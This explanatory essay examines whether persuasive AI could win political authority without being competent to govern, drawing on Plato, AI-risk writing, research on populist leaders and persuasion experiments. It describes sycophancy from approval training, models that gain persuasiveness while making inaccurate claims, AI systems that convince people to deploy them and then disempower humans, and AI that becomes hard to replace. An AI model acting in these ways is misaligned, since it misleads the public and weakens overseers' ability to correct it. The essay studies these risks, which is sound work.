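# Persuasive AI in political leadership: the risk that systems win public trust without being competent to govern

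## The claim and what it assumes

The risk of persuasive AI in political leadership is that citizens or officials might hand political decisions to an AI system because it speaks convincingly, even though it governs badly. This is still a hypothesis. Nobody has observed all of it, but politicians already ask chatbots for advice, and Albania has given an AI system the title of minister. The worry extends a much older one about human politics, that the people best at winning an audience may be poor at running a state.

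Most of the systems in question are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text to produce text and are the basis of today's chatbots. An LLM can also serve as an agent, a system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as sending messages or placing orders, to reach a goal. An LLM can advise a minister as a chatbot, and could in principle do some of the minister's work as an agent.

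Persuasion means changing what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them, whether or not what is said is true. Competence to govern is the ability to direct institutions so that they achieve stated public aims, which includes setting priorities, carrying out decisions, handling crises and correcting errors. The two abilities overlap, since a finance minister who cannot persuade the cabinet will achieve little. The hypothesis concerns a system that is very persuasive but not competent enough to govern, among people who cannot tell that it lacks competence.

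### The chain of steps

In this scenario, an AI system persuades well, and people give it authority because they infer from its fluency that it is competent. Its decisions are poor, but it explains them well enough to keep its standing, and by the time the damage is plain, it has become hard to replace. Any of these steps could fail to happen, so the whole scenario is less likely than any one of them.

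*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), a paper on the use of LLMs in public debate, cites evidence that conversations with an AI can change voters' preferences on contested issues. Convincing people that an AI should set a tax is harder than changing their opinion about the tax, and the scenario requires the AI to do the harder of the two. It also requires AI systems to be better at persuading than at governing for some time. If the two abilities improve together, a system persuasive enough to win public trust will also be competent to govern.

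The habit of inferring competence from fluency used to be fairly sound. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) describes this habit in offices that handle public comments, which treat coherence and a well-built argument as rough signs of effort and knowledge because writing well used to take work. Once a machine does the writing, these qualities no longer reliably indicate the sender's effort or knowledge, even if every submission is honest. The paper's example concerns letters to agencies, so extending it to political leadership assumes that voters judge a would-be ruler in the same way.

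Some evidence suggests that the inference from persuasiveness to public trust fails easily. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to a chatbot they have come to see as politically biased. In the stronger version of the treatment, respondents rated the chatbot less persuasive by 0.31 standard deviations. Their general trust in chatbots fell by 0.10, and their support for politicians who use AI to gather information on policy fell by 0.24. These shifts are modest and followed a short exposure, but they point to a difficulty for any AI in power, because governing means choosing between interests and those who lose out will see the system as partisan.

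Trust then has to turn into authority. This happens through deference, when people adopt a system's judgement in place of their own, or let it decide, without checking the substance. Many people who find a chatbot impressive would still object to it running a ministry. Where the law reserves public office for human beings, a machine can gain authority only through an officeholder who defers to it.

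The scenario also assumes that the system's decisions are poor, which depends on what they are compared with. A mediocre system might govern better than the officials it displaces, and the handover would then improve results, whether or not it was legitimate. So the scenario requires a system that is worse than the available humans, or worse in some respect that matters more than the improvements.

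A persuasive system can explain away a bad record only where feedback is weak, meaning there is little independent information about whether its earlier advice or decisions turned out right. In government, feedback is often late and hard to interpret. A pension reform takes decades to show its effects, and inflation has several causes at once, so it is always possible to argue fluently that the policy was right and circumstances were unlucky. Human ministers regularly do this. Such explanations are less convincing for power cuts and uncollected rubbish, because the public notices those failures quickly.

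How hard an AI system is to replace depends on how much work people have handed over to it. A government that has only bought a chatbot for its policy unit can cancel the contract. The researcher Paul Christiano described the extreme case in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, as a world that has delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, people have no other options, the system could stop them from undoing the change, and almost everyone doing anything does not want it undone. Anyone proposing the scenario has to explain how a state that starts with a chatbot comes to depend on AI nearly as much as that while the results are bad.

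### Voters who defer and officials who defer

Voters can defer to an AI by backing a candidate who promises to follow it, or by voting as a chatbot advises. A single vote rarely decides anything, so each voter has little reason to check the AI's advice. But millions of such voters can change a government, and if they all consult the same model, their mistakes will not cancel out. However, elections are public and give voters a regular chance to change their minds.

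An official who defers to an AI system can move a budget or a police force the same afternoon, without anyone outside the room knowing why. But officials have staff who can check a recommendation, and they are personally accountable for the result. Officials may also come to defer without deciding to. An official who signs a system's drafts for a year because the first fifty were fine has stopped making the decisions and didn't notice when that happened.

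The public and officials can differ in how much they trust an AI system. A system could effectively direct a country because a few dozen officials trusted it, even if voters never did. Or it could win over voters while the civil service went on checking everything. We can therefore infer little about ministers' trust in AI from evidence about the public's, or vice versa.

### The orator and the doctor

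Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925) contains the oldest well-known statement of the worry. Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric, tells Socrates that he has often visited the sick with his brother or other doctors. When a doctor could not persuade a patient to accept medicine or surgery, Gorgias did so by rhetoric alone. He also claims that if an orator and a doctor went to any city and competed in speech before the Assembly for the post of physician, the orator would get it if he wanted it (456b–c).

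Socrates does not dispute that this could happen, but he asks whom the orator can convince. Gorgias agrees that the orator is more convincing than the doctor only to a crowd, meaning people who do not know medicine. So someone without knowledge convinces others without knowledge better than the expert does. The orator does not need to know the facts, only a way of appearing to know them.

Gorgias has a better case than this exchange suggests. In the first half of his story, persuasion helps a doctor by getting a patient to take the medicine he needs. Earlier in the dialogue, Gorgias points out that Athens owes its harbours and walls to the advice of two orators, Themistocles and, in part, Pericles, rather than to its builders. A state needs people who can get a sound plan adopted. The danger arises when it appoints people for their skill at getting chosen instead of the skill the post requires.

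The analogy with AI is imperfect because Plato's orator knows no medicine, whereas an LLM has been trained on a great deal of medical text and may answer a clinical question well. It might still be unable to run a hospital, and a listener would find that harder to notice than ignorance of medicine.

A later passage (521) comes closer to how developers make chatbots. Socrates asks whether a statesman should struggle with the Athenians, like a doctor, to make them as good as possible, or serve their wants and humour them. Callicles recommends serving them, which Socrates calls a flatterer's work. Developers commonly train models on human approval, adjusting them to produce more of the answers that people rate highly. The best-known form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A high rating doesn't prove that an answer was right, and one possible by-product of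 the training is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### A small model of misplaced trust

Simple arithmetic makes Socrates' point about the crowd more exact. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement. Suppose that people's trust in a system is a weighted average of its results and the impression it makes, all on scales of 0 to 10:

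trust = f × results + (1 − f) × impression

The weight f runs from 0, where people judge by impression alone, to 1, where they judge by results alone. System A scores 9 for impression and 3 for results, while System B scores 5 for impression and 7 for results.

| Weight on results (f) | Trust in A | Trust in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

People trust A more whenever f is below 0.5, even though B governs more than twice as well on this scale. This threshold equals A's lead in impression divided by the sum of that lead and B's lead in results, here 4 / (4 + 4). If B's results rise from 7 to 9, the threshold drops to 0.4, so a bigger difference in performance narrows the range of f in which people mistakenly trust A more, but still leaves a wide one.

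The gap between persuasion and performance is the amount by which trust in a system exceeds what its results would justify. In the model, it equals (1 − f) × (impression − results). At f = 0.2, the gap is 4.8 points for A and −1.6 for B, so people trust B too little. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. It can refer to how well a forecaster's stated probabilities match what happens, or how well a user's trust matches a system's reliability. A public with a low f is poorly calibrated because it trusts some systems too much and others too little.

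The formula assumes that people see the results as they are. If they instead learn of A's results only from A, and A reports them as 8, trust in A becomes 9 − f, which is higher than trust in B at every value of f. Even a public that cared only about results would pick the wrong system. Feedback therefore has to come from a source other than the system, and telling people to judge a system by its record may achieve little if the system writes that record.

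A second simplification, which favours the hypothesis, is that the model treats impressions as unrelated to ability. In practice, a good impression is often some evidence of ability. The weaker that evidence is for AI, the more plausible the scenario becomes.

### The idea in writing on AI risk

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) already describes much of the mechanism. It distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Trial and error cannot help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because there is no similarly quick test of success. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap between how well we can do the two kinds of task. He expects that legislation may become good at appearing to solve problems, eventually through increasingly convincing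 narratives about where the world is going.

His scenario, however, has no ruler. Many systems across the economy and the state each pursue some proxy very capably, and the harm comes from the choice of proxy. He also thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, doubted that the slow version was stable. He argued that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to undo the manipulation, and that people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose everything else. The same objection applies to an AI that governs badly, because someone can use other, good systems to expose it if they are available.

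In *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) considered chatbots, recommendation feeds and software that coaches a human persuader. He expected the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve as well, with a moderate net decline in society's collective judgement. In his account, people and movements use the tools on one another. This harm doesn't require anyone to appoint an AI to a position, though a public that reasons worse would presumably also choose worse advisers.

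Beth Barnes's 2021 essay on risks from AI persuasion suggests why AI systems might become good at persuasion before they become good at long-term planning. Developers can train for persuasion because a conversation lasts minutes or hours and its success shows quickly, while planning over months gives little feedback, and gives it late. It also costs less to check whether an explanation persuaded a rater than to pay an expert to check whether it was correct. The essay also describes how an assistant could win trust without relying on fluency. The assistant proves right on everyday matters that its users can verify, so they also believe it on matters they can't. That mistake seems more reasonable than trusting an assistant because it speaks well, and therefore more dangerous. Barnes nonetheless estimated the whole threat at perhaps a tenth of the size of the standard worry about AI systems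 with the wrong goals.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of a slow loss of control. It argues that even incremental improvements in AI can undermine human influence over the economy, culture and the state. People exert explicit control through voting and consumer choice. The conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, also describes an implicit control, which is that social systems tend to serve human preferences because they need human participation to function. That reason weakens as AI replaces the people taking part. The loss of control in this account comes from replacement, and would occur even if the AI systems were unpersuasive and excellent at their work.

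*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The scenario of a persuasive but incompetent AI ruler is instead most plausible if progress is uneven or states hand over power early, because steady progress would tend to make the ruler more competent.

### What sets it apart from other risks

Power might also pass to AI because AI is better at making decisions. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* argues that AI systems will become much more competent than humans at decisions, so people will allocate most decisions to them, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will go badly by human standards. The page's main counterargument is that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them. In the inferiority argument, people are right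 to trust AI's competence, and the problem lies in values. In the persuasive-ruler scenario, they are wrong about its competence, so good evidence could correct their mistake.

A small group of people could use AI to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways this could happen: AI workforces loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to advanced capabilities in fields such as weapons design, strategy and persuasion. All three assume AI much more capable than the systems of the time, and in each, someone deliberately uses it to take power. Persuasive AI could help a coup by producing propaganda, but the coup would work only if the AI were competent at the tasks it was given.

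The third case is an AI that deceives to gain power. AI Impacts quotes Richard Ngo on systems that convince people it is safe to deploy them widely and then use their positions to disempower humans. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who has inherited a vast company and must hire an adult to run it, but cannot tell from interviews, work trials or references which candidates have his interests at heart. Cotra is worried about disloyal candidates, but the child would have the same difficulty identifying incapable ones. He may discover incapacity sooner, though, because an incapable manager cannot perform well for years, while a disloyal one has reason to.

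This risk does not require hostile intent. The developer may have wanted a helpful product, the official may have wanted good advice, and the system may have no aims about power. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue more generally that such harms can arise from systems that are helpful and harmless in each conversation. Such a system could therefore pass tests for deception or bad motives.

### From bad government to catastrophe

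Bad government is common, and countries usually survive it. AI misrule would become a catastrophe only if it could escape the limits that normally contain human misrule.

When government offices rely on the same AI model, they can all repeat a single error. Ministries staffed by different people tend to make different mistakes, so one office notices what another missed. If each of five offices has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking some danger, and their errors are independent, all five will overlook it once in 100,000 cases. If all five rely on the same model and share its blind spot, they will all overlook it once in ten cases, and a second opinion from another office won't help. Real offices fall between these extremes, because human officials also share sources such as newspapers and their errors are not fully independent.

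Human expertise can also disappear. An administration that leaves its forecasting to a model for ten years will have fewer people who can forecast or judge the model's forecasts, as auditors retire and no one trains successors. To replace the model, the administration would then have to rebuild a profession, probably under pressure and with the model as its main source of advice.

Both weaknesses matter most in a crisis, when a system that has advised acceptably for years could fail. Christiano expected an unrecoverable failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when automated systems face conditions unlike those in their training and one breakdown sets off others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy of AI risks, similarly describes a gradual loss of control in which smaller disruptions wear down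 resilience until a critical event triggers the catastrophe. It classes this risk as unintentional and allows for AIs of varying competence.

Ordinary misrule is usually limited because it needs many people's cooperation. Forethought notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a working population, who can refuse an absurd order, carry it out slowly or quietly fix it. Opponents who want power have good reason to publicise failures, courts and elections offer ways to remove a government, and neighbouring states do not share its mistakes. Officials have also long relied on human specialists who overstate the importance of their own field, and democracies have coped with that. An AI that only advises leaves nearly all of these checks in place. They weaken if AI agents also carry out decisions, and if other countries come to rely on the same system.

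The worse an AI system governs, the sooner people without expertise will notice, and the less time it will have to displace experts and spread through the ministries. A plainly incompetent AI ruler is therefore unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A more troubling system would earn its authority by doing well at whatever the public can see and check, but be weak in the rare decisions for which nobody has yet been able to test it.

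## Human leaders who won support and governed badly

Human politics offers a partial test of the scenario in which an AI system wins public trust without being competent to govern. If leaders who win support and govern badly are common and keep their jobs, the weakness in public judgement already exists, and the scenario requires only a new kind of candidate. If voters or colleagues usually remove such leaders quickly, anyone proposing the scenario has to explain why an AI system would last longer.

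No data set ranks heads of government by both persuasiveness and results. The closest evidence is research on populists, whom political scientists now mostly identify by their rhetoric. *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) studies how economies fared under such leaders over more than a century.

### Who counts as a populist

Funke and colleagues call leaders populist if they divide society into "the people" and "the elites" and claim to be the only true representative of the people. This rhetoric has to dominate both the campaign and the term in office. Economic policy plays no part in the definition, so Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Alberto Fujimori in Peru both qualify despite their business-friendly policies. An older definition in economics treated reckless spending as part of populism, so a study using it would have found poor economic results almost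 automatically.

To apply their definition, the three economists gathered 770 books, chapters and articles on populism and searched them for the names of all 1,482 people who had led one of 60 countries since 1900. They counted leaders as non-populist if this literature did not mention them or did not describe them in the required terms. This left 51 populists from 28 countries, or 3.4% of all the leaders. Their classifications match those of two other research teams with similar definitions in 86% and 91% of overlapping cases. The match is weaker, at 61% and 68%, with two lists of Latin American leaders that also take economic policy into account.

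The definition of populism suits the study's question but is awkward for studying persuasion. Ronald Reagan, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair all count as non-populists because attacks on an elite were not central to their politics, yet all three were persuasive. The study therefore compares one way of winning support with all the others, some of which also worked very well. Its results can show that a style of speaking may bring people to power who then govern badly, but not that persuasive leaders in general govern worse than unpersuasive ones.

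### The comparison country

Populists often take office after a crisis. The economists estimate that the outbreak of a banking crisis raises the chance that a populist comes to power by more than 40 percentage points. A country that has just had a crisis might have grown slowly under any leader, so comparing it with the average country would be unfair.

The study's main method, synthetic control, deals with this by building an artificial comparison country out of real ones. For each populist episode, an algorithm assigns weights to countries that never had a populist leader. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. The algorithm chooses them so that the weighted average of these countries' GDP follows the populist country's as closely as possible during the 15 years before the populist took office. The weights then stay fixed, and the average in later years shows how the country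 might have developed under someone else.

In an invented example, a mix of 60% Country X and 40% Country Y closely matches the populist country's past. Over the next 15 years, income per head rises from 100 to 140 in X and from 100 to 130 in Y. The comparison country therefore reaches 0.6 × 140 + 0.4 × 130 = 136. If the populist country reaches only 122, its income per head is about 10% below the comparison country's.

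Funke and colleagues found that 15 years after a populist leader took office, GDP per head was on average about 10% lower than in the comparison countries. Inequality of income after tax hardly changed, though the historical data on inequality are poor. Public debt was up to 10 percentage points of GDP higher.

They also tested the method on cases where it should find no gap. When they pretended the populists had taken power in other countries, the gap was a quarter to a third as large. When they moved each populist's arrival five years back, the paths stayed together until the real date. Both results make it less likely that the method itself produces such gaps.

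The timing of the loss matters as much as its size. The populist countries fall visibly behind their comparisons only after two or three years, and another of the study's methods shows populists doing no worse than other leaders for the first three. That is close to a full term in many countries, so a first re-election campaign may take place before much damage is visible. Even later, a loss of 10% over 15 years comes to about 0.7% a year. A country can fall behind its comparison by that much and still get richer every year, and its voters never see the comparison country. In terms of the simple model of trust given earlier, voters may want to judge by results but have little evidence to use.

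### Long careers, and what they prove

Many populist leaders lasted in office, although an influential view in economics held that they would bring on a short boom and then a crash that forced them out. Over a career, the average populist in the data spent more than eight years in office, twice as long as the average non-populist. Populists were also about twice as likely to return to power after leaving it (31% against 16%).

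Voter support may not be the only reason populist leaders stayed in office while the economy fell behind. They may also have made themselves hard to remove. Judicial independence, the fairness of elections and press freedom all declined after they took office, relative to the comparison countries. *Populists in Power* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch 2024), a summary of the research, argues that populists obstruct democratic changes of government by distorting elections and influencing courts and media. These leaders may have won office through persuasion and kept it through such obstruction, and the data on tenure cannot show how much each contributed.

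### How well the result holds up

Populists do not come to power at random, and no statistical method fully corrects for that. Whatever led a country to choose a populist, such as a slow decay of its institutions, might also have slowed its growth. It helps that the comparison countries had similar trends in institutional quality and similar histories of crises, but researchers can match countries only on factors that have been measured.

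Chuang, Holian and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "Populist Leaders and the Economy"*, reproduced the study's simpler regressions, which compare growth in the years after a populist takes office with growth in other years. When they added the years 1915 to 1945, which those regressions had left out, the estimated loss over 15 years fell from 0.73 to 0.53 percentage points of growth a year. The p-value rose to 0.17, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The five-year estimate fell by more than half. Small changes in how they dated and selected periods of populist rule made almost no difference. They did not retest the synthetic control results, so the replication weakens the supporting evidence more than the main finding.

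Close local elections allow a cleaner test of cause and effect. When a populist candidate for mayor wins or loses by a few votes, the result is largely luck, so towns that narrowly elected a populist should otherwise be similar to towns that narrowly did not. *What Policies Do Populists Pursue When in Power?* (Dörr, Potrafke and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies of such elections. In Italy, the share of public contracts that ran over their planned cost was about 5 percentage points higher under right-wing populist mayors than under other mayors, and towns paid off slightly less of their debt. In Austria, mayors from the right-wing populist Freedom Party had no detectable effect on unemployment, debt or the make-up of the budget, though political polarisation increased. These studies best isolate the effect of populists in office, and they find modest harm or none, though a mayor can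 do less harm than a president. The evidence for large harm comes from national comparisons, which are harder to interpret.

The label "populist" may be too broad. In *From Rhetoric to Reality*, Fortunato, Singh and Pecoraro (2024) used the same list of leaders to study public spending and corruption, and found that populist governments differed by ideology, period and region. Some delivered orthodox, technocratic policies and others experimented. Funke and colleagues also acknowledge exceptions, naming Evo Morales in Bolivia and Getúlio Vargas in 1950s Brazil as populists whose countries achieved sustained growth. Rhetoric is therefore a poor guide to how any particular leader will govern, and a leader who wins by it will not necessarily fail.

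This evidence makes it plausible that popular leaders can do lasting economic damage and stay in office for years. It doesn't give a probability for the AI scenario. The 3.4% of leaders counted as populists were classified by how they spoke, and some of them governed well.

### Why the chosen leader may not be the best one

Research on organisations and small groups distinguishes leadership emergence (whether other people come to see someone as a leader) from leadership effectiveness (how well that person then leads). Elections do not separate the two. Choosing leaders by their appeal would be a sound method if the same qualities produced both.

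*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2014) combined earlier studies of narcissism, a trait that involves an inflated view of oneself and a wish for admiration. More narcissistic people were more likely to emerge as leaders, apparently because they tend to be more extraverted. But narcissism had no overall relationship with how supervisors, subordinates and peers rated leaders' effectiveness. Only the leaders' own ratings of their effectiveness rose with their narcissism. The paper also found that moderately narcissistic leaders did best, a pattern the overall result does not show.

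These ratings come from colleagues, who may again be judging the impression a leader makes, so they are weaker evidence than a firm's accounts would be. If they are right, though, the trait helps people win the job but has no bearing on how well they do it. A group that selects on such a trait gets leaders of roughly average ability when it could have had the ablest. The same would hold for a state that picked an AI adviser for its fluency, if fluency had nothing to do with ability. The state would do worse than picking at random only if it selected for something that harms advice, such as a readiness to flatter.

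Talking more also seems to help people become leaders. MacLaren and colleagues (2020) tested this "babble hypothesis" in small groups working on simulated tasks. Groups were more likely to name people who spoke for longer as leaders, even after the researchers accounted for intelligence and personality. The study measured how long people spoke, not the quality of what they said. Talking may still be a fair sign of effort or interest among strangers who have an hour together, but it isn't one in a chatbot.

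Voters may even respond to candidates' faces. Todorov and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of rival candidates for the US Congress and asked who looked more competent. The candidate who looked more competent had won more often than chance, although the participants did not recognise the faces and some saw them for only a second. Antonakis and Dalgas (2009) found a similar result when they showed Swiss children photographs of candidates from French parliamentary elections and asked which of them should captain a boat on an imaginary voyage.

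The correlation between looking competent and winning may have explanations other than voters favoring competent-looking candidates. A party might run its most presentable candidates where it already expects to win. Most voters also know which party they prefer before they see a photograph, so a candidate's face could decide only a fairly close race. Both studies examined who won, but neither tested whether the winners who looked competent were any worse in office than the losers would have been, so they don't establish a gap between appeal and performance.

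### What voters reward

First impressions would matter less if voters corrected their mistakes at the next election. In what political scientists call retrospective voting, people keep a government that has done well and remove one that has done badly. They don't need to understand its policies, but they do need to connect outcomes with decisions.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined US data on disasters, government spending and election returns. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 in future damage. They conclude that voters' behaviour gives governments a reason to spend too little on preparedness, causing large losses to the public.

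Voters notice disaster relief more easily than prevention. A family that receives a relief cheque knows who sent it, but may never learn that a levee kept its house from flooding. The benefits of preparation may also come under a later president. Given what they can see, voters can reasonably prefer a leader who responds well to disasters over one who prevents them.

Some researchers defend voters more directly. Gasper and Reeves (2011) found that US voters punished officials for severe weather, which nobody controls, but responded much more strongly to what the officials did about it. When a governor asked for federal disaster aid and the president refused, voters punished the president and rewarded the governor. This was a fairly discriminating judgement about a public decision that was easy to attribute. A later study, reported in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness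 Spending* (2021), traced opposition to preparedness spending to missing information and misconceptions about its advantages over relief, not to a lack of personal experience of disasters. If that is right, better information could change what voters reward.

So voters do judge results, but mainly those they can see and attribute to someone. A government that relied on AI could make responsibility harder to assign, since a minister and a software supplier can each blame the other. Experiments with AI advisers can test more directly than elections whether individuals correct their trust when the feedback is clear.

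### What removes human leaders, and whether it would remove an AI

Elections are only one of the limits on a bad leader, and most populists have left office in other ways. Of the 72 populist spells in office that Funke and colleagues identified, 58 had ended by December 2020. Elections or term limits ended 20 of those. Impeachment or a military takeover, domestic or foreign, ended another 18, and 15 ended in resignations, many of them messy. Three leaders died through illness or accident, and two died by suicide.

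Some of these limits work poorly for an AI system. A term limit applies to a person in office, so a system that only advises a minister can stay when the minister's term ends, much as permanent civil servants do. Its contract will eventually expire, but renewing a software contract attracts far less attention than an election. Developers do replace their models much more often than countries replace their presidents. A new version may govern better than the old one, but it has no record of its own, and officials who trusted the old version will probably trust a new one with the same name.

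The opposition could still attack a minister who relies on a failing system, and other developers would still want the contract. Of the limits on human leaders, rivalry probably carries over best to AI, at least while several suppliers compete and someone outside the government can tell that the system is failing. Without that knowledge, the contract could go to whichever system impresses the buyer most, even if its advice is no better.

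Legislatures and courts would keep their powers too, unless a government weakened them. In *How Populism Harms Prosperity*, Magistro and Menaldo (2025) studied populists who controlled both the executive and the legislature, and found slower income growth for more than a decade, followed by a gradual recovery. This is consistent with a hostile legislature limiting the damage, though governments with full control may also differ from others in other ways. An AI system with no goal of gaining or keeping power would have no reason of its own to weaken a court, but a politician who benefited from the system might still do so.

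Parties restrain leaders because their members want to keep their own seats, and a leader who looks likely to lose the next election puts those seats at risk. A party should find an AI system easier to drop than a popular president, as long as people can still do the system's work. The system has no faction and no patronage to hand out, and its removal is unlikely to bring crowds into the streets. The main obstacle may be that the politician who introduced it would have to admit the mistake.

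A populist movement that controls a state can outlive the leader whose appeal brought it to power. Juan Perón died in office in Argentina in 1974, and his wife Isabel succeeded him. Hugo Chávez died in Venezuela in 2013, and Nicolás Maduro took over. Funke and colleagues treat each succession as a continuation of the same populist episode, and Venezuela's was still running when their data ended. Human leaders die and computer programs do not age, but these cases suggest that this difference matters less than it might seem.

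## Experiments on how well AI persuades

An AI system could repeat the pattern of popular leaders who govern badly only if it can win people over. Overlapping teams at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, have run two sets of large experiments on how well chatbots do this. In the first, they compared many ways of building and instructing a chatbot to find out what makes one persuasive. In the second, they tested chatbots against skilled human persuaders.

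### How the researchers measured persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the issue in writing with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statements again. The researchers told the model to argue for a stance from a politically balanced list of 707. Participants had to complete two exchanges to be paid and could continue for up to ten. On average, they completed seven exchanges in nine minutes.

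The persuasive effect is the average final rating among people who had such a conversation, minus the average in a control group who did not. If the first group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 points. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so the conversation is the likely cause of the difference. An average effect of 8 points can mean that everyone changed their rating a little or that a few people changed theirs a lot.

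Across all the versions tested, the average effect was 9.4 points. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more than the message did. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but their experiments were smaller. When Hackenburg's team contacted participants again a month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

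### What made the chatbots more persuasive

After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer adjusts its behaviour in a stage called post-training, which can include training on human approval. Hackenburg's team tried two forms of post-training aimed purely at persuasion. First, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations they had collected, which made no measurable difference to the models' persuasiveness.

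Their other method used a reward model, a second AI model that scores the first one's replies. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two openly available models from Meta, this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. The smaller of the two rose from about 6 points to 9, according to Hackenburg and colleagues in the preprint of the study. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Its gain of about half is in line with the 51% that the researchers report as the largest gain from post-training. On commercial models, which developers had already heavily post-trained, the method added only 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8.

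The developers' own post-training could matter more than that. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. They could not see what OpenAI had changed.

Model size mattered less. Each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a model trained with a hundred times the computation of the largest in the study would gain 3.2 points, slightly less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

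The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader encourages people to talk about their own experience. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. Its effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the simplest instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simplest instruction, but they might still work well when humans use them, since the experiment tested only the models' use of them.

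Tailoring arguments to the listener made them only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and sometimes also details such as age, gender and party. This added an average of 0.4 points across methods to a baseline of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found no clear gain from tailored messages. These results give little support to the common fear that political AI will exploit each voter's particular weaknesses.

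The successful methods all increased the number of factual claims in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions, and for 75% among the commercial models. These figures are correlations, because the researchers varied the models and instructions rather than directly varying the number of claims.

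### The cost in accuracy

The researchers then used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 of these claims. Its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate, which is fairly good for political argument. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

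| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to the Meta models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Meta models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Largest Meta model told to make facts up | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

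The instruction to supply facts also made claims less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o received it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. On these averages, people who talked to this more persuasive version heard at least 15 accurate claims instead of at most 8, and more than 9 inaccurate ones instead of about 2.

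Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what combining the most effective model, instruction and training would do. The effect would be 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. Such a system would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average version they tested.

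The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making more claims, rather than the reason people were persuaded. In the last row of the table, a model told to invent facts became less accurate and no more persuasive. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, having more inaccurate ones had no extra effect. A model may run short of solid facts and go on producing sentences that resemble them, though the study did not test this. If the inaccuracy is a by-product, a developer could in principle build a chatbot that is both very persuasive and accurate, but a developer who measured only persuasion would have no reason to make it accurate.

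### AI against expert persuaders

A chatbot that moves opinion by 10 points may be no better than a good human speaker. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and the researchers have since revised it. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, and registered their plans publicly before collecting the data. They used six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are newer than those in the first study. In the experiments on opinions, they told the models to rely on facts because that had worked best before.

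The method was much the same. People rated one of ten UK policy stances, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the stance again. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told the participants whether the persuader was a human or a machine.

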